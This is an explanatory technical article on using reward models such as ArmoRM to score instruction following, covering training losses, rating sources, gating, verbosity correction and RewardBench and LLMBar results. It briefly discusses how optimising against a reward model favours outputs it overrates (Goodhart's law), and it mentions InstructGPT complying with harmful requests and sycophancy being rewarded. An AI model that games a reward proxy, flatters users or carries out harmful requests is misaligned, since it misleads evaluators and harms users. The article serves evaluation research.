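# Using reward models to score instruction following in aligned language models

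## Why reward models are used to judge instruction following

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one or more numbers predicting how people, or other models, would rate that response. Developers built reward models to train other systems, at first simulated robots and Atari-playing programs, then programs that summarise text, and later chat assistants. During training, the assistant produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Researchers now also use the same networks to score automatically how well a finished language model does what users ask.

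Suppose a team runs two versions of a model on the same 1,000 prompts, each asking for a creative answer, and wants to score how well each version follows that request. Nobody has collected preferences about creativity on such prompts, no script can recognise a creative paragraph, and having three people judge each of the 2,000 answers would take 6,000 human judgements. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Amulet*, when they tested a method for steering a model, as it writes, towards preferences such as "creative", "concise" or "uplifting". They thought it difficult to find a preference dataset that matched such open-ended preferences, so they took an existing reward model, ArmoRM, and used the one of its outputs that predicts ratings of instruction following.

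### Preference data and the two training losses

A preference dataset holds prompts, two or more responses to each, and a record of which response someone preferred or how they rated each. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the common procedure, in which a labeler reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, sometimes also marking by how much. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used rankings instead. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used the resulting reward model, which drew on 33,000 prompts, to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

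To build the scorer, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The most common training recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the chance that one response wins depends only on the difference between the two scores:

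$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point means about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 about 88. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

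The loss is 0.13 when the network orders a pair correctly by 2 points and 2.13 when it orders a pair incorrectly by 2 points, so most of the learning comes from badly wrong pairs.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and they shifted the scores so that the labelers' own sample answers averaged zero. A score of 3 from such a model means little unless it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

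Regression starts from different data. Labelers rate each response on its own, often on a five-point scale, and the network learns to predict the rating $s$ by minimising the squared error:

$$L = \big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2$$

One network can have several such outputs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained one with five, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and they place ArmoRM in the same family. A regression score is a predicted rating, so it has a unit, but ratings are coarse. In 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators who compared the two responses directly still consistently preferred one.

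Wang and colleagues could compare the training methods fairly because they collected both kinds of label for the same responses. They used RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Their best regression model reached 93.0, their ordinary Bradley-Terry model 91.5, and a Bradley-Terry variant that gives more weight to strong preferences 92.7. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method. On the benchmark's hard chat questions, where guessing earns 50 per cent, earlier Llama-3-70B reward models trained on any of three older datasets scored 60 per cent or less, while the same base model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80 per cent.

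The labels are noisy too. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and Lambert and colleagues cite accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70 per cent on older preference test sets because the annotators disagreed. A reward model learns the tendency of a particular group of raters, so when those raters disagree, even a perfect model of the group will often fail to predict an individual rater's verdict.

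### A training signal and a metric

Researchers began early on to use reward models as a metric as well as a training signal. Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose among versions of a model, and also to judge a contest between two coauthors over who could write the best introductory prompt for GPT-3.

Training and evaluation use scores differently. A training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt and pushes the model towards the higher-scoring ones, so the order of scores within each prompt matters. An evaluator wants to measure the model accurately without changing it, usually by averaging scores over many prompts. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that accuracy on individual pairs and accuracy in ranking whole systems do not always go together. A reward model that is good enough for training may therefore still rank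 two finished models in the wrong order.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters. Training favors whatever raises the score, including outputs the reward model overrates by mistake. If the same reward model then grades the trained model, it overrates those outputs again. For this reason, Gehrmann wants researchers on reward models and on evaluation metrics to share their methods, but argues that neither tool can replace the other.

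Meta's developers used their reward models for both purposes, with precautions, as they explain in *Llama 2* (2023), the report on their chat model. They compared candidate versions by reward score to save money and time, then asked people to rate the major versions. On a test set with three annotators per answer, the reward scores tracked the human ratings well. The developers also kept a second, more general reward model, trained on public data, to guard against Goodhart's law, and saw no divergence. They still suspected that their main reward model might favour their own chat model. When they used GPT-4 as the judge instead, the lead over ChatGPT shrank, though the latest version still won more than 60 per cent of comparisons. The team with the 1,000 creative prompts largely avoids this problem if nobody has trained either version against the reward model that will score it.

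### What counts as following an instruction

Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, use the term broadly: a system follows instructions when it reaches the right output from a written description of the task, where older systems needed large sets of labelled examples. Measurement calls for something tighter. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, break an instruction into $n$ constraints, decide for each one whether the response meets it ($j_k = 1$) or not ($j_k = 0$), and take the share:

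$$\text{instruction following} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

A user might ask for a creative product description that is under 80 words and does not mention the price. Anyone can check the length and whether the price appears, but deciding whether the description is creative takes judgement.

Instruction following is separate from general response quality. A well-written description of 120 words still breaks the length limit that a dull one of 70 words meets. Wen and colleagues tried to keep general quality out of their data by drawing all the responses to a given instruction from a single model. Their annotators also discarded pairs in which the responses differed markedly in writing quality or in style that the instruction had not asked for. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar distinction by having labelers rate each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and record separately whether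 it had attempted the right task and met the stated constraints.

Alignment is broader than instruction following. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and following instructions is only one part of being helpful. A model can therefore comply fully with a request it should have resisted. They call this perhaps the greatest limitation of their own models, which in most cases did what the user asked even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Similarly, one of the wishes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is "sycophantic", and a response that flatters the user shamelessly deserves full marks for following that instruction.

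### Four ways to measure it

Human raters set the standard, but hiring them is expensive. Wen and colleagues recruited 22 students, two of whom judged each response that a script could not check. The pairs reached an agreement of 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scripts can check word limits and formats exactly but cannot judge tone. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare responses. It can apply any criterion that someone can write down, but its judgments vary from one sample to the next. In the same study, a majority vote over five samples raised one judge's correlation with the human ranking from 0.42 to 0.48 but took five times the computation.

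A conventional reward model scores each response in a single pass. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) reports that two reward models built for instruction following took 0.3 and 0.4 seconds per group of responses. At the slower speed, scoring one group for each of 1,000 prompts would take about seven minutes.

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | High, and it grows with every response | Moderate; raters disagree and panels differ | Guidelines and trained raters |
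| Programmatic checks | Close to nothing | Exact | Constraints that code can verify |
| LLM judge | One or more model calls per judgement | Varies between samples; voting steadies it | A written criterion and a capable model |
| Reward model | One pass through a network per response | Same input, practically the same score | A model whose training ratings suit the task |

Repeatability is easy to overrate. A reward model with a taste for long answers will show that taste on every run.

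### The assumption of transfer

An off-the-shelf reward model needs only computing time. A reward model for creativity is harder to get because it needs a targeted preference dataset, meaning one collected for the particular behaviour or users being evaluated, and the team has none (see the last cell of the table).

Judges trained without targeted data are usually somewhat less accurate. Gehrmann tested this on a related problem, deciding whether a source article supports a summary of it. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on human judgements of this question correlated with human raters at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best of several LLM judges. Gehrmann still considers a general judge potentially useful where no dedicated training data exist, and the case for an off-the-shelf reward model is similar.

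Using a reward model as a judge assumes that ratings learned on other prompts, and from other raters, carry over to the evaluator's own prompts and wishes. If the standard does not fit, the evaluator can do little to correct it. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes reward models that take a written principle as an extra input, alongside the prompt and response. A conventional reward model has no such input, so the word "creative" can enter only through the prompt, and the model scores responses by what its original raters considered a good answer. The ratings behind ArmoRM's instruction-following output come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, rather than from people.

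There is some encouraging evidence that reward models can predict the judgments of new raters. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 per cent on the training labelers to 69.6 per cent on the new ones. But all five groups belonged to one contractor team and worked under the same researchers, so the new raters were probably similar to the old ones. Gehrmann expects accuracy to fall further when the raters differ more, because a reward model often learns the policies of the organisation that built it, for instance on which requests an assistant should refuse.

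Results on new prompts are much less encouraging. Wen and colleagues had judges rank several responses to the same instruction and compared the rankings with human annotation, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The best of eight dedicated reward models averaged 0.133, compared with 0.513 for the best general language model, Gemini-3-Flash. ArmoRM was not among the eight, and the test was severe because filtering had removed most of the differences in polish that a reward model might otherwise pick up. Two versions of a model may also differ more visibly than several answers from one model do, and an average over 1,000 prompts can reveal a difference that single comparisons hide, provided the errors do not favour one version. Still, these figures make it very risky to assume that reward models transfer to new prompts, especially for judging creativity, since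 even the LLM judges in this study did worse on style than on numbers and formats when checking one constraint at a time.

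## How ArmoRM turns a response into scores

ArmoRM gives each response 20 scores. Nineteen come from objective heads, outputs that each predict one kind of rating, such as truthfulness, verbosity or instruction following. The last is the gated score, which combines the other 19 into a single number, correcting for verbosity and using weights that depend on the prompt. An evaluator could plausibly report either the instruction-following head's score or the gated score as a measure of instruction following, but the two can rank responses differently.

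Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind *HelpSteer2-Preference*, announced ArmoRM in a blog post in May 2024 and described it more fully in June in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted a reward model whose scores people could inspect. For example, a developer who could see that 40 per cent of a score came from helpfulness and 60 per cent from length could remove the part due to length. The name stands for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model. "Absolute" means that the heads learn from ratings of single responses rather than choices between two.

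### The backbone and the heads

The network's backbone, its main body, has the design of Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues took the backbone's starting parameters from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, rather than from Meta's own model.

ArmoRM joins the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ into one text and passes it through the backbone's 32 layers. At the last token (a word or piece of a word), the final layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, $f(x, y)$, which represents the whole exchange. Each head multiplies these numbers by 4,096 weights of its own and adds up the results. To find the weights, the team minimised the squared gap between predicted and actual ratings:

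$$\min_{\theta,\, w}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert w^\top f_\theta(x, y) - r \big\rVert^2 \tag{1}$$

Here $r$ is the list of ratings for a response, $w$ holds the weights of all the heads, $\theta$ holds the backbone's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. Equation 1 also covers training the backbone, but Wang and colleagues froze it and fitted only the heads. This let them compute the 4,096 numbers once per example, save them, and run an ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

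Freezing the backbone limits what a head can detect. Each of the 19 heads computes a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers. If those numbers don't encode whether a product description mentions the price, no choice of weights can recover that information.

Wang and colleagues preferred ratings to pairs because pairs lose information. Once a developer has turned ratings into pairs, a 5 against a 1 looks exactly like a 3 against a 2. They merged eight datasets of rated responses:

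| Dataset | Rated examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score |
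| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Rating by a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preferences | 2,400 | None of its own; shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following head |

The datasets used different scales, so the team rescaled every rating linearly to lie between 0 and 1. True-or-false safety labels became 1 and 0. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both have a head for helpfulness, but the team kept them separate because about 200 people in the United States had rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback under a different rubric.

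Merging also left most ratings blank. A HelpSteer example has five ratings and nothing for the other 14 heads. Wang and colleagues left the blanks out of the loss, so the error for one example is

$$\sum_{i \in M} \big(w_i \cdot f(x, y) - r_i\big)^2,$$

where $M$ is the set of heads for which the example has a rating. Since the backbone stays fixed and no two heads share weights, this amounts to 19 separate regressions. The instruction-following head learned from UltraFeedback and the small mathematics set alone. The 200,000 Prometheus examples had no effect on it, and neither did any of HelpSteer's human ratings.

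### Where the instruction-following ratings come from

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains about 64,000 instructions from six public datasets. Each instruction has one response from each of four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each rating.

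The rubric for instruction following splits a request into a goal and restrictions, which include style, format and method. A wish for a creative answer therefore falls within its scope. The five levels are:

| Rating | When GPT-4 should give it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The response is irrelevant to the request |
| 2 | It deals with one aspect, and poorly |
| 3 | It meets the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other, or departs slightly from both |
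| 4 | It nearly matches the request, with minor departures |
| 5 | It meets every requirement |

GPT-4 could rate a response without listing the constraints or counting how many it met. The earlier request was for a creative product description under 80 words that does not mention the price. A creative description of 120 words with no price meets two of the three constraints, so it scores 0.67 under Wen and colleagues' formula. Under the rubric, GPT-4 could treat the extra length as a minor departure and give a 4, or decide that the response neglects the restrictions and give a 3. The head learned to predict GPT-4's rating, so a value of 0.67 from the head does not mean that the response obeyed two thirds of the instructions.

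GPT-4 could also score answers on criteria that were not in the user's request. In one example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. A two-sentence answer recommends the morning or afternoon and suggests consulting a professional. GPT-4 gave it a 3 because it lacked detail and did not discuss factors that might affect the timing, neither of which the user had asked for. Two much longer answers received a 5. Cui and colleagues present the example as a success because GPT-4 noticed the missing detail, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model did what the user asked might well disagree. One example does not show how often this happened across the dataset.

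GPT-4 saw all four responses to an instruction at once. Cui and colleagues did this to keep its standards consistent, and they think the cross-references helped. ArmoRM, however, scores each response alone. If GPT-4 gave a mediocre response a higher rating because the other three were worse, the head was trained on that rating as if it depended only on the response itself.

Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against people's on 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. Three students judged each pair as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. It agreed with the majority of the three 68.6 per cent of the time. Random answers would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for general human preference, but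 weaker evidence for the instruction-following ratings, because the students compared whole responses and did not apply the rubric.

The mathematics set makes up about 1 per cent of the head's training examples, so the head's behaviour depends mostly on UltraFeedback. A separate head, trained on CodeUltraFeedback, covers requests for code. The two heads have similar names in ArmoRM's list of outputs, where the general instruction-following head is seventh and the code head is eighteenth. An evaluator who picks the wrong one will get plausible numbers and no error message.

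### Weighting the heads by prompt

Ranking responses by a single number requires deciding how much each head should count. Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid. Safety, for instance, should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all for a mathematics problem. They added a small gating network that takes the prompt and outputs one weight, or gate, for each head. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and a final softmax step makes the gates positive and makes them sum to 1.

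The gating network takes as input the list of 4,096 numbers that the backbone produces at the end of the prompt. The code on Hugging Face, where the team released the model, finds this position by searching for the last point where a user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If it finds no such point, it stops with an error, so an evaluator has to format each prompt and response as a chat.

The backbone processes text from left to right, so the response cannot change the gates. All responses to a prompt therefore get the same gates, which usually differ from one prompt to another. A gated score of 0.1 may reflect mostly safety on one prompt and mostly helpfulness on another.

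The released model differs slightly from the paper's description in two ways. First, the settings published by RLHFlow, the project behind the release, include a "temperature" of 10, so the program divides the network's raw outputs by 10 before the softmax, which makes the gates more even. With two heads and raw outputs of 10 and 0, the gates would be 0.73 and 0.27, whereas without the division the first head would get almost all the weight. Second, the program then multiplies the gates by a learned scale, so they may not sum to exactly 1.

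### The verbosity penalty

Wang and colleagues found that most of the heads were highly correlated with verbosity. Positive gates cannot remove a bias that the heads share, because a sum of scores that all rise with verbosity will rise with it too. Before applying the gates, the team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}} \tag{2}$$

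The verbosity head is the one from HelpSteer, so the penalty depends on how wordy human raters would find the response, not on a count of its words. Each head has its own penalty $\lambda_i$. The team chose it so that, on a reference dataset $D$, the adjusted head had no correlation with verbosity:

$$\operatorname{Corr}_D\big(r_i',\, r_{\text{verbose}}\big) = 0 \tag{3}$$

The ArmoRM paper used UltraFeedback as the reference dataset and Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of scores and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

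The zero in equation 3 applies only to UltraFeedback. The reason is easiest to see with ordinary (Pearson) correlation, for which the right penalty is the slope of the head against verbosity, or how much the head rises for each point of verbosity. Suppose the slope on UltraFeedback is 0.3, so the team sets $\lambda_i$ to 0.3. On a new set of prompts that ask for detailed stories, the slope might be 0.5. The adjusted head would still rise by 0.2 for each point of verbosity. On prompts where the raw head shows no link with verbosity at all, the adjusted head would fall by 0.3 per point and punish wordier answers for no reason. (These slopes are invented.)

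Even on UltraFeedback, the correlation is zero only across all the responses together. Longer answers to some prompts could still score too high if longer answers to others score too low. This matters because an evaluator compares answers to the same prompt.

### A worked example

The gated score $R$ is the sum of the adjusted heads, each multiplied by its gate $g_i$:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x, y) \tag{4}$$

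As an example with invented numbers, suppose that only two heads have any weight for some prompt: helpfulness, with a gate of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.3, and instruction following, with a gate of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.2. Response A is wordy and response B is brief.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness head | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Instruction-following head | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Verbosity head | 0.80 | 0.40 |
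| Adjusted helpfulness | 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.46 | 0.66 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54 |
| Adjusted instruction following | 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.44 | 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.52 |
| Gated score | 0.6 × 0.46 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.452 | 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.532 |

The raw instruction-following head gives A and B the same score, but B's gated score is 0.08 higher. That lead comes entirely from the penalty. Without it, A would win by 0.660 to 0.636, because A is slightly more helpful.

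The two scores measure different things, so neither result is wrong. If the user had asked for a thorough answer, the gated score would have penalised A for following the instruction. If GPT-4 tends to overrate long answers when judging instruction following, the tie on the raw head overstates how well A followed the instruction.

### How the gates learned their weights

To train the gating network, Wang and colleagues froze everything else and used the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses, with one extra number, $\beta$:

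$$\min_{\phi,\,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{\beta R_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{\beta R_{\text{chosen}}} + e^{\beta R_{\text{rejected}}}}\right] \tag{5}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the gating network's parameters. The loss needs $\beta$ because gated scores lie close together. In the worked example B leads by 0.08, which the plain Bradley-Terry formula turns into a 52 per cent chance that a rater prefers B. With $\beta$ at its starting value of 100, the same lead gives a chance of more than 99.9 per cent. Training then adjusts $\beta$ along with $\phi$.

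Wang and colleagues trained the gates on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, with a third of the pairs coming from UltraFeedback. In the conference version of the paper, they report that training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card and that the gates scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.9 for fixed weights. The pairs mostly record which response a rater preferred overall, so the gated score predicts overall preference, of which instruction following is only one part.

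The learned weights can be hard to interpret, even though Wang and colleagues built the model to be interpretable. Their model card, which documents the released model, shows the three largest weights for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". After the verbosity correction, code complexity has a weight of 0.199, verbosity −0.109 and instruction following 0.079, although the prompt has nothing to do with code. Probably the code-complexity head also responds to some quality of ordinary text, and the gating network uses it because the training loss rewards any weighting that predicts the preferred response. A head's name describes the ratings it learned from, and may be a poor guide to what it contributes to the gated score.

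### Which score users get

Most users get the gated score by default. The model card includes a function that returns only this score. The released code also puts it in the output called "logits", where general-purpose software usually looks for a model's answer. Argilla's *RewardModelScore*, a tool for scoring whole datasets with a reward model, likewise adds a single score to each response. In an example from its documentation, ArmoRM scores two correct answers to "How much is 2+2?", giving the full sentence 0.117 and the bare "4" 0.103. Since correct answers can score this low, the gated score is not a percentage of instructions followed.

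To read the instruction-following head, an evaluator has to run the model directly, as in the model card's longer example, and take the seventh value from the "rewards" output (index 6 in Python, which counts from zero). The program computes these values before it applies the verbosity penalty, so they are not corrected for verbosity.

An evaluator can also apply equation 2 to the instruction-following head alone and ignore the gates, because the released model includes the table of penalties. In the worked example, this gives 0.44 for A and 0.52 for B. This score excludes helpfulness, safety and the other heads, but still relies on a penalty that the team fitted to UltraFeedback.

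Converting a head back to the original rating scale takes some care. For the HelpSteer heads, Wang and colleagues multiply by 5 and subtract 0.5, so a rating of 0 corresponds to 0.1 and a rating of 4 to 0.9. They try this on one response to the synonyms prompt:

| HelpSteer head | Human rating | ArmoRM's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 |
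| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 |

The model card has no such formula for the instruction-following head. If the team spaced UltraFeedback's five levels in the same way, multiplying the head's value by 5 and adding 0.5 would recover the rating. That is uncertain, because the paper gives UltraFeedback's scale as 1 to 10, which is the range of its overall score, while GPT-4 rated instruction following from 1 to 5. An evaluator who needs scores on GPT-4's 1-to-5 scale can score a few hundred UltraFeedback responses and fit a straight line from the head's values to GPT-4's ratings. The conversion doesn't affect which of two responses scores higher.

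Rounding can create false ties. The model card's example loads the model in a 16-bit number format, in which values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. A head may therefore give identical scores to two responses whose unrounded scores differ by less than that. Loading the model in 32-bit format avoids the problem but uses more memory. The ready-made function also truncates conversations longer than 4,096 tokens, so the score for a very long response may reflect only its first part.

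The heads don't estimate how reliable each prediction is, so an instruction-following value of 0.60 looks the same whether UltraFeedback contained thousands of similar prompts or none. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a later reward model on Hugging Face, also uses attribute regression and then gating, but it predicts a normal distribution of likely ratings for each attribute. Its developers report that rewards with low uncertainty are more reliable.

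## What a RewardBench rank establishes

ArmoRM scored 89.0 out of 100 on RewardBench, the highest of the open models listed by Lambert and colleagues, who released the benchmark in March 2024. This is good evidence that ArmoRM can pick the better of two responses when one is clearly better. It is much weaker evidence that ArmoRM can measure instruction following, because only about a fifth of the total score depends on pairs that researchers built to test this, and the 89.0 comes from ArmoRM's gated score, not its instruction-following head.

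### How the benchmark works

Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the pair counts as correct if the chosen response gets the higher score. The model's result is its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs it gets right, so random guessing would give about 50 per cent. The size of the gap between the scores does not affect the result, so a chosen response that scores 0.001 higher counts as much as one that scores 5 higher.

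Lambert and colleagues sorted nearly 3,000 pairs of responses into four categories, chosen so that one response is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. They added a fifth category from older preference datasets, where the labels mostly record annotators' opinions.

| Category | Pairs | Sources | What the reward model has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
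| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two collections of chat questions | Good and poor answers, often from models of very different ability |
| Chat Hard | 456 | LLMBar, MT-Bench | Responses that follow the instruction and responses that only look good |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest, Do-Not-Answer, new refusal data | Refusals and harmful answers; helpful answers and needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack, PRM800K | Working and buggy code; right and wrong mathematics |
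| Prior sets | About 17,200 | Four older preference test sets | Responses that annotators preferred and those they did not |

The categories differ greatly in difficulty. One part of Chat compares answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model. Eighteen of the top 20 models scored above 90 on Chat as a whole, so the category barely distinguishes them. On Chat Hard, the same 20 models ranged from 47.1 to 76.8.

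Pairs count equally within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety. In Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues gave the 447 mathematics pairs extra weight so that mathematics and code count the same. In the prior sets, each of the four datasets counts equally, since otherwise 9,000 pairs of summaries would swamp the rest. The prior sets as a whole get half weight because their labels are noisy and their tasks poorly defined. The total is therefore

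$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior sets}}{4.5}$$

and for ArmoRM it comes to

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = \frac{400.35}{4.5} \approx 89.0$$

### What the total hides

Wang and colleagues compared ArmoRM with a much larger reward model, with two GPT-4 models acting as LLM judges, and with FsfairX, the Bradley-Terry model from which ArmoRM took its backbone:

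| Judge | Total | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B reward model | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 |
| FsfairX (8B) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 72.6 |

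"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" concludes that ArmoRM performs nearly as well as a model more than 40 times its size, and that it could replace GPT-4 at lower cost in many annotation jobs. The overall RewardBench score supports both conclusions, but the score on Chat Hard, the category closest to instruction following, supports them much less.

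ArmoRM trails the 340B model by 10.3 points there. It makes up most of the difference on Reasoning and on the prior sets, whose labels Lambert and colleagues trusted least. Leaving out the prior sets widens the gap in the average from 0.3 points to 1.2.

ArmoRM leads GPT-4 Turbo by 4.8 points overall, and almost half of that lead comes from Reasoning. On Chat Hard the lead is 2.5 points, or 11 pairs out of 456. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so another sample of pairs could easily put GPT-4 Turbo ahead.

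Other models' scores vary much more across categories. Prometheus 8x7B, an open language model trained to grade responses, has a respectable total of 75.3. It scores 93.0 on Chat but 47.1 on Chat Hard, which is slightly worse than guessing. An evaluator who chose it by its total would get a judge that could not reliably tell an answer that follows instructions from one that is only well written.

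### The pairs that test instruction following

Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 419 come from LLMBar. Zeng, Yu and colleagues built LLMBar to test whether LLM judges can recognise the response that follows the instruction (*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, 2023). They thought existing test sets relied too heavily on taste. Human annotators had agreed on only 66 per cent of the pairs in one earlier dataset and 63 per cent in another, when chance agreement would be 50 per cent.

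LLMBar has a natural set and an adversarial set. For the natural set, Zeng and colleagues took 100 pairs from existing preference data and checked each by hand. If neither response was objectively better at following the instruction, they edited the pair or threw it out.

In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong response is designed to be attractive. Most of these pairs rely on a second instruction that resembles the first. As an invented example, suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and a similar instruction asks how to get it out of a cotton shirt. A weak model answers the carpet question briefly but correctly, while a stronger model writes a detailed guide to cleaning the shirt, which is better written but doesn't answer the user's question.

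Zeng and colleagues then had four ChatGPT-based judges assess each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. Colleagues who had not built the set judged a sample of 80 pairs and agreed with one another 94 per cent of the time.

ArmoRM did far better on the natural pairs than on the adversarial ones:

| LLMBar subset | Pairs | Where the wrong response comes from | ArmoRM's accuracy |
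|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference data | 93.0 |
| Neighbor | 134 | A stronger source answers a similar instruction from the same dataset | 67.9 |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT answers a variant of the instruction that GPT-4 wrote | 77.2 |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4 writes a good-looking answer that is unhelpful or wrong | 66.0 |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers construct the pair themselves | 69.6 |

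Across the four adversarial subsets, ArmoRM picked the right response in 225 of 319 pairs, or 70.5 per cent. The smallest subsets allow only rough conclusions, because with 46 pairs the margin of error is about 13 points either way.

These results were a large improvement on those of the first reward models that Zeng and colleagues tried in 2023. Two came from AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit, and a third, SteamSHP, compared two responses directly. Averaged over the five subsets, they scored between 38 and 44 per cent, where guessing would score 50. One of the AlpacaFarm models got only 17.9 per cent on the Neighbor pairs, so it must have consistently preferred the polished answer to the wrong question. The same model scored 68 per cent on ordinary pairs, so a reward model can seem competent on those and still fail badly at this task.

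Better prompting raised GPT-4's average across the four adversarial subsets from 73.1 per cent with a plain prompt to 82.8 when Zeng and colleagues gave it general rules, had it write criteria for the particular instruction, and had it draft its own answer for reference. ArmoRM averages 70.2 on the same subsets. So although ArmoRM beat both GPT-4 judges on Chat Hard in Wang and colleagues' table, an older GPT-4 with a careful prompt did considerably better on the adversarial LLMBar pairs. An evaluator can improve an LLM judge through its prompts, but ArmoRM has no comparable prompt to improve.

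LLMBar is also a narrow test of instruction following. Most of the adversarial pairs test whether a judge notices that a response has answered a different request. The team with 1,000 creative prompts wants to know which answers are more creative, and both versions of its model will probably answer the right request nearly every time. Zeng and colleagues deliberately removed pairs where the choice depends on such matters of taste. A high LLMBar score is therefore a minimum requirement for the team's judge, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge would recognise creativity.

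### A rank for the gated score

Wang and colleagues' RewardBench entry is "ArmoRM + MoE", where MoE (mixture of experts) is their name for the gating. They report no RewardBench result for any single head.

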